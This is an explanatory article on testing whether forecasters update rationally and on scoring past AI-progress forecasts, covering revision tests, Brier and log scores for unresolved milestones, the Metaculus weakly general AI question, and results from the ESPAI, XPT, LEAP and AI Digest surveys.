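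### Does one revision predict the next?

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed checking whether past revisions help predict later ones. If r(t) is the change in the forecast between rounds t − 1 and t, the analyst estimates

r(t) = α + β × r(t − 1) + error

For a well-formed forecast, α and β should both be zero. A positive β means rises tend to follow rises, as they would if forecasters absorbed news slowly. A negative β means forecasters tend to reverse themselves, because they overreact or their answers are noisy. If a respondent accidentally answers five points too high this year, their forecast will seem to have risen five points and will probably fall back next year.

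The LessWrong post *is metaculus slow to update* applies this kind of test to Metaculus forecasts. Questions with fewer predictions were more likely to show negative correlations, which the post attributes to noise. The questions with the most predictions showed a positive correlation of roughly 0.1, judged by eye. At that level, a ten-point rise would be followed on average by a further rise of about one point, so the crowd was at most slightly slow to update.

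A positive correlation between successive changes in a group's average forecast doesn't prove that any member updates too slowly. Suppose two experts both start at 30%, and each privately learns of a different result that doubles the odds, so each moves to 46%. They then read each other's evidence and both move to 63%. The average has risen by 16 points and then by 17, even though both experts used their evidence perfectly.

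### Does a revision predict the remaining error?

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko's 2015 method uses the outcome as well. If F(t) is the forecast in round t, the analyst estimates

outcome − F(t) = α + β × [F(t) − F(t − 1)] + error

If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction forecasters had just moved, so they hadn't moved far enough. A negative β means they had moved too far. Suppose that in each round they move a fraction G of the way from their old forecast to the best forecast available. The remaining distance is (1 − G)/G times the distance they have just moved, so β should equal (1 − G)/G. A β of 0.5 would mean that they move two-thirds of the way.

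For example, suppose that LEAP repeated its question about METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. If the median forecast doubled from 3.4 hours to 6.8 and the final figure was 9.6, the panel would have revised its forecast by one doubling and still been too low by about half a doubling. That fits a β of 0.5, but it also fits a panel that updated perfectly and was then surprised. The organiser would need many questions with unrelated outcomes to distinguish slow updating from bad luck. The test can't yet be used on HLMI dates, because there is no outcome from which to calculate the forecast error. As in Nordhaus's test, the group's average can show a positive β simply because members have different information.

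### Movement and uncertainty

Another test needs no outcome. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a working paper that a journal published in 2021, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should also, on average, be getting surer. They define two quantities for a series of probabilities:

movement = Σ [p(t + 1) − p(t)]²

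uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For any well-formed forecast, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Over a single step from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). The forecaster already knows p, and p − p′ averages zero by the martingale property, so the whole expression also averages zero.

Suppose an expert gives a milestone a 30% chance by 2040, then 36%, 41% and 47% in the next three rounds. Movement is 0.06² + 0.05² + 0.06² = 0.0097. Uncertainty should have fallen by about that much on average, but it rose by 0.039, from 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) to 0.249 (0.47 × 0.53).

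However, this series could come from a perfect forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, so each day without one slightly raises his chances. Similarly, the expert might think that the milestone will arrive by 2040 unless research stalls, in which case the probability would fall to zero. For the average revision to be zero, the chance of moving from 30% to 36% must be 30/36. The next two rises must have chances of 36/41 and 41/47. Multiplying the three gives 30/47, or 64%, so this suspicious-looking run was the most likely result. In the other 36% of cases, the probability falls to zero and uncertainty drops sharply, which balances the average.

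A single series is strong evidence of a mistake only if the forecast moves a very large amount. For a rational forecast that starts at 30%, Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound gives at most a 5% chance of total movement above 4.2, and a sharper bound lowers that threshold to about 2.5. An expert would have to make around 250 ten-point revisions to reach even the lower threshold. Too little movement in a single series is never strong evidence of a mistake, because a rational forecast can approach certainty in tiny steps.

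With many series, the analyst can average the excess movement and divide by its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin suggest doing this only when total movement across the data is at least 3, which would take more than 300 series like the expert's. A ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction above 1 suggests overreaction or neglect of base rates, while one below 1 suggests underreaction or clinging to first impressions. The test cannot detect biased revisions from 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero, so a panel that always jumped from 50% to 75% would pass.

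The test also needs probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if forecasters report only an expected value, any series of those values, however much it swings, could be the likely result of rational updating. Without knowing how uncertain the forecasters were, an analyst can't tell whether a ten-year change in an expected date is large. Published median years have the same drawback.

Noise in the answers also inflates movement. If each answer contains a random error with standard deviation σ, the errors add 2σ² to the expected movement per revision. A standard deviation of five percentage points adds 0.005, which is more than the average movement per revision in the expert's series. Respondents who answer a year apart without seeing their old answers could easily be that inconsistent.

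When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers' forecasts of 291 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. To produce this, random error would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which they consider implausible. Excess movement was also a fairly stable trait among people who made many forecasts, with a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of a year.

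### How accurate forecasters revise

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) also used data from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. They studied 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions and could revise their forecasts whenever they liked. To avoid circularity, they randomly split each person's questions in half and used revision habits in one half to predict accuracy in the other.

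The Brier score measures accuracy by squared error. Here it ranged from 0 (perfect) to 2, and always answering 50% scored 0.5. A forecaster with average habits and no training scored 0.36. The scores below are predictions with one habit changed at a time.

| Habit | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question (1.1 or 2.8) | 0.39 | 0.33 |
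| Average size of a revision (10 or 31 points) | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that re-enter the old number (1% or 37%) | 0.35 | 0.37 |

People who made small, frequent revisions were more accurate. Superforecasters fit this pattern, averaging 5.1 forecasts per question with revisions of 11 points, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample.

Small revisions seem to be mostly a sign of a good first forecast. Forecasters whose revisions were one standard deviation smaller had first forecasts that were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate, but last forecasts that were only 0.04 more accurate. How often forecasters revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts, but frequent revisers' last forecasts were 0.18 standard deviations better. An expert who gives a poor first answer would therefore gain little by deliberately making small revisions.

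Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated the last forecasts as if everyone had made larger or smaller revisions. Making the revisions 20–30% larger reduced error by only 0.3%, so they were about the right size on average. This result is compatible with Augenblick and Rabin's 20% excess movement, because a forecast can swing back and forth unnecessarily and still end at a reasonable probability. The samples also differed, because Atanasov and colleagues included only people who had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

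The project also ran an experiment, randomly assigning about half of its forecasters to an hour of training. The researchers report in Scientific American that the trained group later revised in smaller, more frequent steps and made more accurate forecasts. The training covered several skills, so the experiment can't show that the new revision habits alone caused the improvement.

These findings describe people, and the pattern across questions can differ. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* found that Metaculus forecasts were less accurate on questions with more updating (correlation 0.26). Hard questions probably cause both the errors and the revisions.

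A rule about small steps is also hard to apply to surveys of AI timelines. Half of the tournament's questions lasted 81 days or less, and forecasters could respond to news within hours. Someone who makes independent monthly revisions of about two points will typically have moved about seven points after a year, so a yearly survey would record a single large revision even though each monthly revision was small.

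Forecasters may also overreact to some kinds of news and underreact to others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI experts do the same, they will overreact to minor benchmark results and underreact to the rare important one. A test that pooled all their revisions could find no error on average because the two errors could cancel out.

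### The weakly general AI question on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus predict when the first "weakly general AI" will be announced. Their median date has moved later while capability scores have risen.

| Copy of the forecast | Median date | Months away |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 |

The crowd's forecast date moved 16 months later in 11 months. Between late 2025 and May 2026, METR's highest 50% time horizon at least tripled. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for AGI had been moving earlier until 2025. Anyone who had noticed that trend by August 2025 and moved their own date earlier, expecting it to continue, would have moved in the opposite direction to the crowd.

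Elapsed time could account for much of the delay. If forecasters thought the milestone equally likely to arrive in any month, provided it had not already arrived, their median date would always be the same number of months away, and 11 months without the milestone would move it 11 months later. Under that assumption, elapsed time would explain three of the seven months of delay in the first interval and eight of the nine in the second.

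Elapsed time matters much less if the original curve was steep. Suppose that in August 2025 the crowd had put only 10% on arrival by July 2026, and that its curve rose by four points a month around the median. Elapsed time alone should then have moved the median to the old curve's 55% point, just over a month after the old median. The full curve from August 2025 would show which case is closer to the truth. Forecasts of AI dates are usually wide, so elapsed time probably explains a good part of the delay.

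The question also has strict terms. A single system has to pass a demanding Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam after training on fewer than ten such exams, and learn an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. Strict terms can explain a late date, but they can explain a change in the date only if forecasters came to take them more seriously. That could have happened as models got better at language and mathematics. The date would then have depended on whether anyone would bother to meet the training limits and run the game test, which general capability scores do little to predict. If strict terms were the cause, forecasts for a similar question without them should not have moved later by as much.

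A change in who was forecasting could also have moved the median. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, and a forecast made in early 2025 and never updated still assigns probability to months that have since passed. As such forecasts lose weight, the median can shift to a later date even if nobody has learned anything. Metaculus could check this by comparing the August 2025 and July 2026 forecasts of people who forecast in both months.

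Finally, forecasters may have disagreed about what the scores meant. Someone who had expected scores to rise faster has a reason to move their dates later even as scores rise, which is how Greenblatt reacted to GPT-5 in August 2025. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates earlier in April 2026, so they either read the new results differently from the Metaculus crowd or thought them more relevant to their own milestone. Metaculus's daily record could help show how the crowd read the results. If the median moved earlier after strong results and then slipped back, the crowd treated the results as evidence, but the passage of time outweighed them. If the median didn't react at all, the crowd probably thought the scores had little to do with this question.

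The slip between August and November is harder to explain than the later one, because the passage of three months can't easily account for it. Plausible causes include disappointment with that summer's models and a change in the active forecasters. Elapsed time may be enough to explain the later slip.

To apply the martingale property, an analyst has to convert the median dates into probabilities of arrival by a fixed date. If arrival is equally likely in every month, the three medians imply a 62%, 51% and 38% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. Elapsed time alone would have lowered 62% to about 45%, so other factors account for the remaining seven points. Total movement is about 0.03, and uncertainty is almost unchanged because 62% and 38% are equally far from 50%. Movement therefore exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by about 0.03, which is far too small in one series to show that the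 crowd was irrational.

### Why AI timelines are hard to test

Most surveys of AI timelines have too few rounds for these tests. The four rounds of the ESPAI give three revisions, and so only two pairs of successive revisions for Nordhaus's test. A correlation calculated from two pairs is almost always exactly 1 or −1. For example, the series 30%, 36%, 41%, 47% has revisions of 6, 5 and 6 points. Their correlation is −1, which would suggest that the expert kept reversing course, although every revision was upwards. An analyst would need almost 800 pairs to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1.

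Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters with known biases to see how often each test would detect the biases. Each simulated series had up to 100 revisions, and an unbiased forecaster should have failed a test about 5% of the time.

| Bias | Movement test, 10 series | Movement test, 100 series | Correlation test, 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreaction | 13% | 63% | 14% |
| Overreaction | 10% | 62% | 14% |
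| Neglect of base rates | 9% | 70% | 24% |
| Confirmation bias | 38% | 100% | 87% |

The movement test does better than the correlation test in these cases, but with ten series it misses most biased forecasters. The correlation test may be better at detecting forecasters who overreact and then correct themselves in the next round.

Asking more people or adding milestones helps less than it seems to, because the revisions move together. If n series have an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

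n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent series. Thirty milestones whose revisions have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two, because a breakthrough that brings forward the date for an AI-written novel usually brings forward the others as well. Three hundred experts whose revisions have a correlation of 0.3 are worth only a little over three.

All of these forecasts also reflect the same history of AI progress. If AI progressed faster after 2022 than a sensible person would have expected, both perfect forecasters and people who merely followed the headlines would have moved their dates earlier round after round. We can't observe how the same experts would have reacted to slower progress. Three revisions in the same direction aren't strong evidence either, since three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

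An organiser can avoid the problem of shared history by testing the martingale property within a single round, using a broader version of the consistency check on conditional forecasts. Panelists would list the answers they might give next year, including 100% if the milestone arrives, and the probability of each, without tying them to a benchmark result. The software would again compare the weighted average with today's answer. It should calculate the average itself, because people asked only what they expect to say may give their most likely answer, which would be 10% in the waterfall example when the average is 8%. If the gaps had a standard deviation of ten points across 300 panelists, the average gap would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. News that reaches everyone next year can't affect the result, because panelists give all their answers before it arrives.

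## Scoring earlier rounds

AI has now reached some of the milestones in older surveys, but not others that respondents gave a good chance of being reached by now. Analysts can therefore begin to check the forecasts against events, although most of each probability curve covers future years.

### Scoring a curve before the milestone arrives

A fair score for an earlier survey round has to count the milestones that haven't arrived as well as those that have. Measuring how many years off the forecasts were for only the milestones that have arrived would make even perfect forecasters' dates look too late. Suppose forecasters correctly gave ten years as the median for each of a hundred milestones, and an analyst scores them after five years. Every milestone that has arrived by then came at least five years before its median date, because the late ones aren't in the sample yet.

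Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has relapsed. They want a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, points out that several popular measures for this kind of data aren't proper. Much of the difficulty comes from patients dropping out at different times. An analyst of an AI survey can avoid this by checking every milestone on the same date.

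The simplest proper rule is the Brier score at a date that has passed. If F(s) is the forecast probability of arrival by date s, and A(s) is 1 if the milestone has arrived by then and 0 if it hasn't, then

Brier score at s = [F(s) − A(s)]²

This scale runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, so always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Atanasov and colleagues used a scale with twice the range. The analyst can calculate the score for each year since the survey and average them.

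The log score uses a different formula depending on whether the milestone has arrived:

if it has: −ln(probability placed on the period in which it arrived)

if it hasn't: −ln[1 − F(s)]

A lower score is better here too. The forecaster gave "not yet" a probability of 1 − F(s), so forecasters who expected a wait get credit for it.

In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) derive both rules by first merging all the probability a forecast gives to dates after the scoring date into a single outcome, because an analyst can't yet tell those dates apart. Where the scoring date varies, their proof assumes it is unrelated to when the event happens. An analyst who decides to score a survey because AI has just won a famous competition breaks that assumption, so organisers should fix the scoring dates in advance.

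Two milestones from the 2016 round of the ESPAI show how the rules work. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, lists the median answers. For writing good Python code, they were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. For folding laundry as well as a human, they were 2, 5.5 and 10 years. He judged that by February 2023 AI could do the coding but not the laundry. Suppose the coding milestone arrived during the fifth year, the analyst scores both milestones at the end of that year, and the forecast curves are straight lines between the points.

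| End of year | Python: forecast | Python: Brier score | Laundry: forecast | Laundry: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.00 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.01 | 21% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.02 | 33% | 0.11 |
| 5 | 21% | 0.62 | 44% | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.13 | | 0.07 |

Almost all of the penalty for the Python forecast comes from the year that milestone was reached, and the penalty for the laundry forecast grows each year that milestone remains unmet.

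The Python curve placed 5.7% on the fifth year, so its log score is −ln(0.057), or 2.86. The laundry curve placed 56% on "not yet", so its score is 0.58. These two scores can't be compared, because the score for an arrival depends on the length of the period. If the analyst used months instead of years, 2.86 would become 5.35. The change would add the same amount to every forecaster's score, so it wouldn't affect comparisons between forecasters. A rival who had given each milestone a 10% chance in each of the five years would score 2.30 on Python and 0.69 on laundry, which is worse on laundry but better in total.

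Both rules score only the part of the curve covering years that have passed. Two people who gave laundry 44% by year five get the same score even if one expected it the following year and the other thought it might take a century. This matters most for distant milestones. Suppose one expert gives HLMI a 25% chance by 2030 and another gives it 1%. If it hasn't arrived by then, their log scores will be 0.29 and 0.01, and the sceptic will be slightly ahead. If HLMI then arrived in 2031, the sceptic could fall behind by many times that margin, so early rankings on such a milestone mean little.

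### Why the latest round looks most accurate

A later round usually scores better because its forecasts cover a shorter period. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it does, and respondents know this. At the start of 2026, the chance that it will arrive by the end of 2030 is 41%. If it still hasn't arrived at the start of 2030, the chance is 10%. A forecaster who gives the correct probability p has an expected Brier score of p × (1 − p). That score improves from 0.24 in the earlier round to 0.09 in the later one, even though respondents have learned only that the milestone hasn't arrived.

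Restricting the comparison to milestones still open in 2030 doesn't remove the newer round's advantage. On those milestones, the old answer of 41% would have an expected score of 0.19, against 0.09 for the new answer of 10%. But if the analyst first applies the no-news revision to the old forecast, it also becomes 10%, and the rounds tie. In a real survey, any difference that remains after this revision comes from what respondents gained through news or further thought, or from changes in who answered.

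The alternative is to compare forecasts made the same length of time ahead, such as the five-year forecasts from 2016, scored in 2021, and the five-year forecasts from 2022, scored in 2027. This doesn't require revising the old curve, but the analyst has to wait for the later forecasts to come due, and one period may be harder to predict than the other. An analyst can allow for that difference by also scoring a mechanical rule, such as extending the recent trend, in each period.

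Comparisons between sets of questions can be misleading in the same way. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. It used a version of the log score in which higher is better and 0 means no better than spreading probability evenly over the question's range. The average score when the questions closed was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. He suggested averaging each forecast's score over the time the question was open.

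Prieto found no difference in score between AI questions that resolved within a year of closing and those that took about two years. This is only weak evidence that remaining time doesn't matter, because questions about more distant dates may also have wider ranges, which would make it easier to beat a forecast spread evenly across the range.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

Levermore scored the median forecasts for all 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 round. He did this in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, but checked the forecasts for only the first five and a half years because the survey's definition of "feasible" allows a lab another year to complete a task. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine tasks to become feasible within that period, and judged that ten had. His 90% interval was 7 to 15, because labs may have undisclosed capabilities and some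 of the task descriptions are vague.

AI Impacts' website gives the experts' Brier score as 0.21, but the version on its blog, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, has the same date and gives 0.19. Levermore rounded forecasts below 10% up to 10%, and rounded all others down to the nearest probability that respondents had been asked about. Applying that rule to the table on the website gives 0.21. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty about the outcomes, because judging just one task with a 10% forecast differently would change the score by 0.025.

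A score of 0.21 beats the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, but that standard is easy to beat when most of the tasks were unlikely. A forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The experts were good at predicting how many tasks AI would master, but their overall score was barely better than this forecaster's.

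The experts knew something about which tasks would come first. If their forecasts are interpolated instead of rounded, they averaged 37% for the tasks that Levermore judged feasible and 25% for the others. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got a much worse score of 0.31, although the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The experts lost most of the benefit by being too confident about some tasks. For example, they gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best human players at Angry Birds within six years, and Levermore judged that it hadn't.

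To test whether the experts' forecasts were too late or too early overall, he shifted every forecast later or earlier by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5. All four changes worsened the score in both versions of his analysis, so a large bias in either direction is unlikely. The test can't detect a small bias because, with his rounding, making the dates 1.2 times later changes the forecast for only six of the 32 tasks.

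The total was roughly correct because the errors cancelled out. AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing text and code, and slower in playing games and robotics. Someone who used the survey to plan for the automation of programming would therefore have been misled.

### Benchmarks, a gold medal and revenue

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included short-range forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Three of the AI questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research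 Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group of participants assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected progress to be slower than it was on all four questions, and the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts. On the gold medal question, the Brier score would be 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Their log scores would be 3.8 and 2.5, a proportionally wider gap, because the log score heavily penalises forecasters for nearly ruling out something that happens. The four errors shouldn't be counted as separate mistakes, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get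 all four questions wrong.

The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The participants also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of more than 30. The superforecasters were closer on both questions, which helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

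Individual participants did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. Organisers should therefore publish a simple trend extrapolation alongside a panel's forecast.

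Prieto found a similar split in the Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of AI publications. Some of the computing errors came from a temporary rise in the price of graphics chips. Metaculus analysed all its AI forecasts and found that they clearly beat naive baselines. It argues that claims of near-chance accuracy rest on a small subset of questions or on doubtful assumptions.

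The largest set of recent results comes from AI Digest's 2025 AI forecasting survey, in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the analysis. Participants came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than respondents to the ESPAI did.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
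|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
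| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall. Participants underestimated progress on Cybench, somewhat underestimated it on OSWorld and somewhat overestimated it on SWE-bench. They badly underestimated revenue and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Some people had expected job losses or safety fears to make AI a leading political issue within the year.

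Part of the error in the revenue forecast came from the survey itself, which gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion. That figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that a correct starting figure would have led to a forecast of at most $19.2 billion at the growth rates many participants were assuming. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

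Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, but only 58% did for revenue. The benchmark results are limited evidence of good calibration, because these percentages describe many people's ranges around only five outcomes, and a single surprising model release could have moved several of those outcomes at once.

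The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median participant gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. Questions that rely on a company's own framework need a fallback in case the company changes it.

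LEAP has also had an early miss. Its fourth wave, fielded in November and December 2025, asked for the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. In its report on the wave, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will now resolve at 33% or higher and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

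That conclusion may be right, but a commenter pointed out that the problem set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models solved one each, and together they solved three different problems. The gap between forecast and outcome is therefore about three problems. Luck also matters more when the question asks for a record score. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would score at least 33% on about one set in six, and at least once in four sets about half the time. Panelists who forecast the best model's typical score would have been too low even if they had judged its ability correctly. Asking for the average over several sets would better test what they know about AI.

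### Whether the next round corrected the errors

The direction of the errors shows later respondents how to correct their forecasts, at least on benchmarks. Prieto expected forecasters to have become more bullish after seeing the Metaculus results, and said that he had. The ESPAI's respondents seem to have corrected less than their answers suggest, because six years passed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. A rough reading of the 2022 data puts the median wait for AI to answer open-ended questions well at about three years, down from ten in 2016, and the wait for an AI-written top-forty song at about five years, also down from ten.

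Six years had passed, however, so these answers moved the date for open-ended questions only from 2026 to 2025, and the date for the song from 2026 to 2027. The no-news revision would have moved the dates to about 2027 and 2028 respectively, so respondents expected the milestones only a year or two earlier than that revision implied. Levermore judged that AI was already answering open-ended questions well by February 2023, a few months after that round.

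The Forecasting Research Institute points out that its experts underestimated benchmark progress in the 2022 tournament and again in LEAP's fourth wave. This suggests that the published record of underestimation wasn't enough to remove the bias from a new panel, but it doesn't show that anyone failed to learn, since LEAP's participants and questions were different. While the eighth wave was still open, a new measurement of METR's time horizon exceeded the public's median forecast. The 2025 survey did better on benchmarks, but its participants had very different views about AI from the start, which may explain their accuracy more than learning from earlier mistakes does.

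Forecasts in the 2025 survey also became more accurate while it was open, after OpenAI announced its o3 model and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Different people answered before and after, so part of the change may not be learning, but such a large jump in the reported score surely explains most of it.

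AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it closed on 25 January and again covered benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Its results will show whether people who had just learned that they underestimated revenue by half raised their expected growth rate or kept the same rate and applied it to the higher figure.

Surveys about wind power show why that distinction matters. *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*, by Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, reported forecasts that 163 experts made in 2015. The experts gave a median forecast and a low-cost scenario, with a 10% chance that costs would fall even further. In the five years to 2019, the average cost of electricity from new wind farms fell by 28–36% onshore and 28–49% offshore. Both fell faster than the great majority of experts had predicted even in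 the low-cost scenario.

The team repeated the survey in 2020, and 140 experts answered. They expected costs in 2050 to be 43% lower for onshore wind, and 54% lower for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed, than the experts in 2015 had expected. They predicted roughly the same future percentage decline as before, but from a new, lower starting cost.

For onshore wind, the 2020 forecasts implied that costs would fall by about 13% each time the world's capacity doubled. The long-run historical rate was 10–20%, but between 2014 and 2019 it had been 35–46%. The experts in effect treated the faster decline as temporary. That could be sensible, since falling interest rates and cheaper steel had contributed a little and auctions had put new pressure on prices, but it could also be the same mistake again. The 2020 round included forecasts for 2025, so the team can now check.

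The wind surveys aren't perfectly comparable either. In 2015 the team offered a default figure for the current cost, which most respondents accepted, while in 2020 respondents had to enter their own. The share of invited experts who replied also fell from 34% to 22%. But the team asked for present and future costs in both rounds, so it could separate a change in the starting level from a change in how fast respondents expected costs to change. Organisers of an AI survey can't do this if they ask only for the year of a milestone. They could also ask panelists for the current time horizon and its doubling time, and see which of them changes between rounds.

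### From next year's benchmarks to distant milestones

Most readers of these surveys care about forecasts for the 2040s or later, which nobody can score yet, so they might use short-range accuracy to decide whom to trust. Levermore thinks his results should make people slightly more confident in the experts' unresolved forecasts, but he warns that accuracy over a few years may not predict accuracy over decades.

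The 2022 tournament tested a version of this idea. The organisers divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If all 169 participants were included, each correlation had a standard error of about 0.08, so a correlation of 0.3 would very probably have been detected. Noise in the accuracy scores could still have hidden a weaker relationship, especially since many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

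The tournament found no sign that people who were more accurate in the short run tended to give higher estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. If the same understanding of AI had produced both forecasts, they should have. So although the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters both to the AI results that happened and to extinction, their short-run forecasts are not a good reason to think they are more likely to be right about extinction.

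The 2025 survey bears more directly on timelines. On the benchmark questions, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and those who expected it later scored 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI reports a p-value of 0.39 for the difference, which implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.17. Either group could therefore have a small advantage, but neither was much better than the other.

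The AI Futures Project notes that this group's benchmark forecasts were about right and its median forecast for HLMI was 2030, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for that date. But participants who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would equally support a later date.

Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. An important part of their disagreement is how well benchmarks reflect progress towards AGI, and a high score can't settle that. Survey organisers would learn more from short-range questions that the two sides would answer differently, such as how much of a software engineer's work a company will have handed over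 to AI by next year.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the log scores (lower is better) will be 4.6 for the superforecasters and 2.4 for the experts. If he hasn't, they will be 0.01 and 0.09, which are close because the superforecasters' probability of "no" was only about 1.09 times the experts'.
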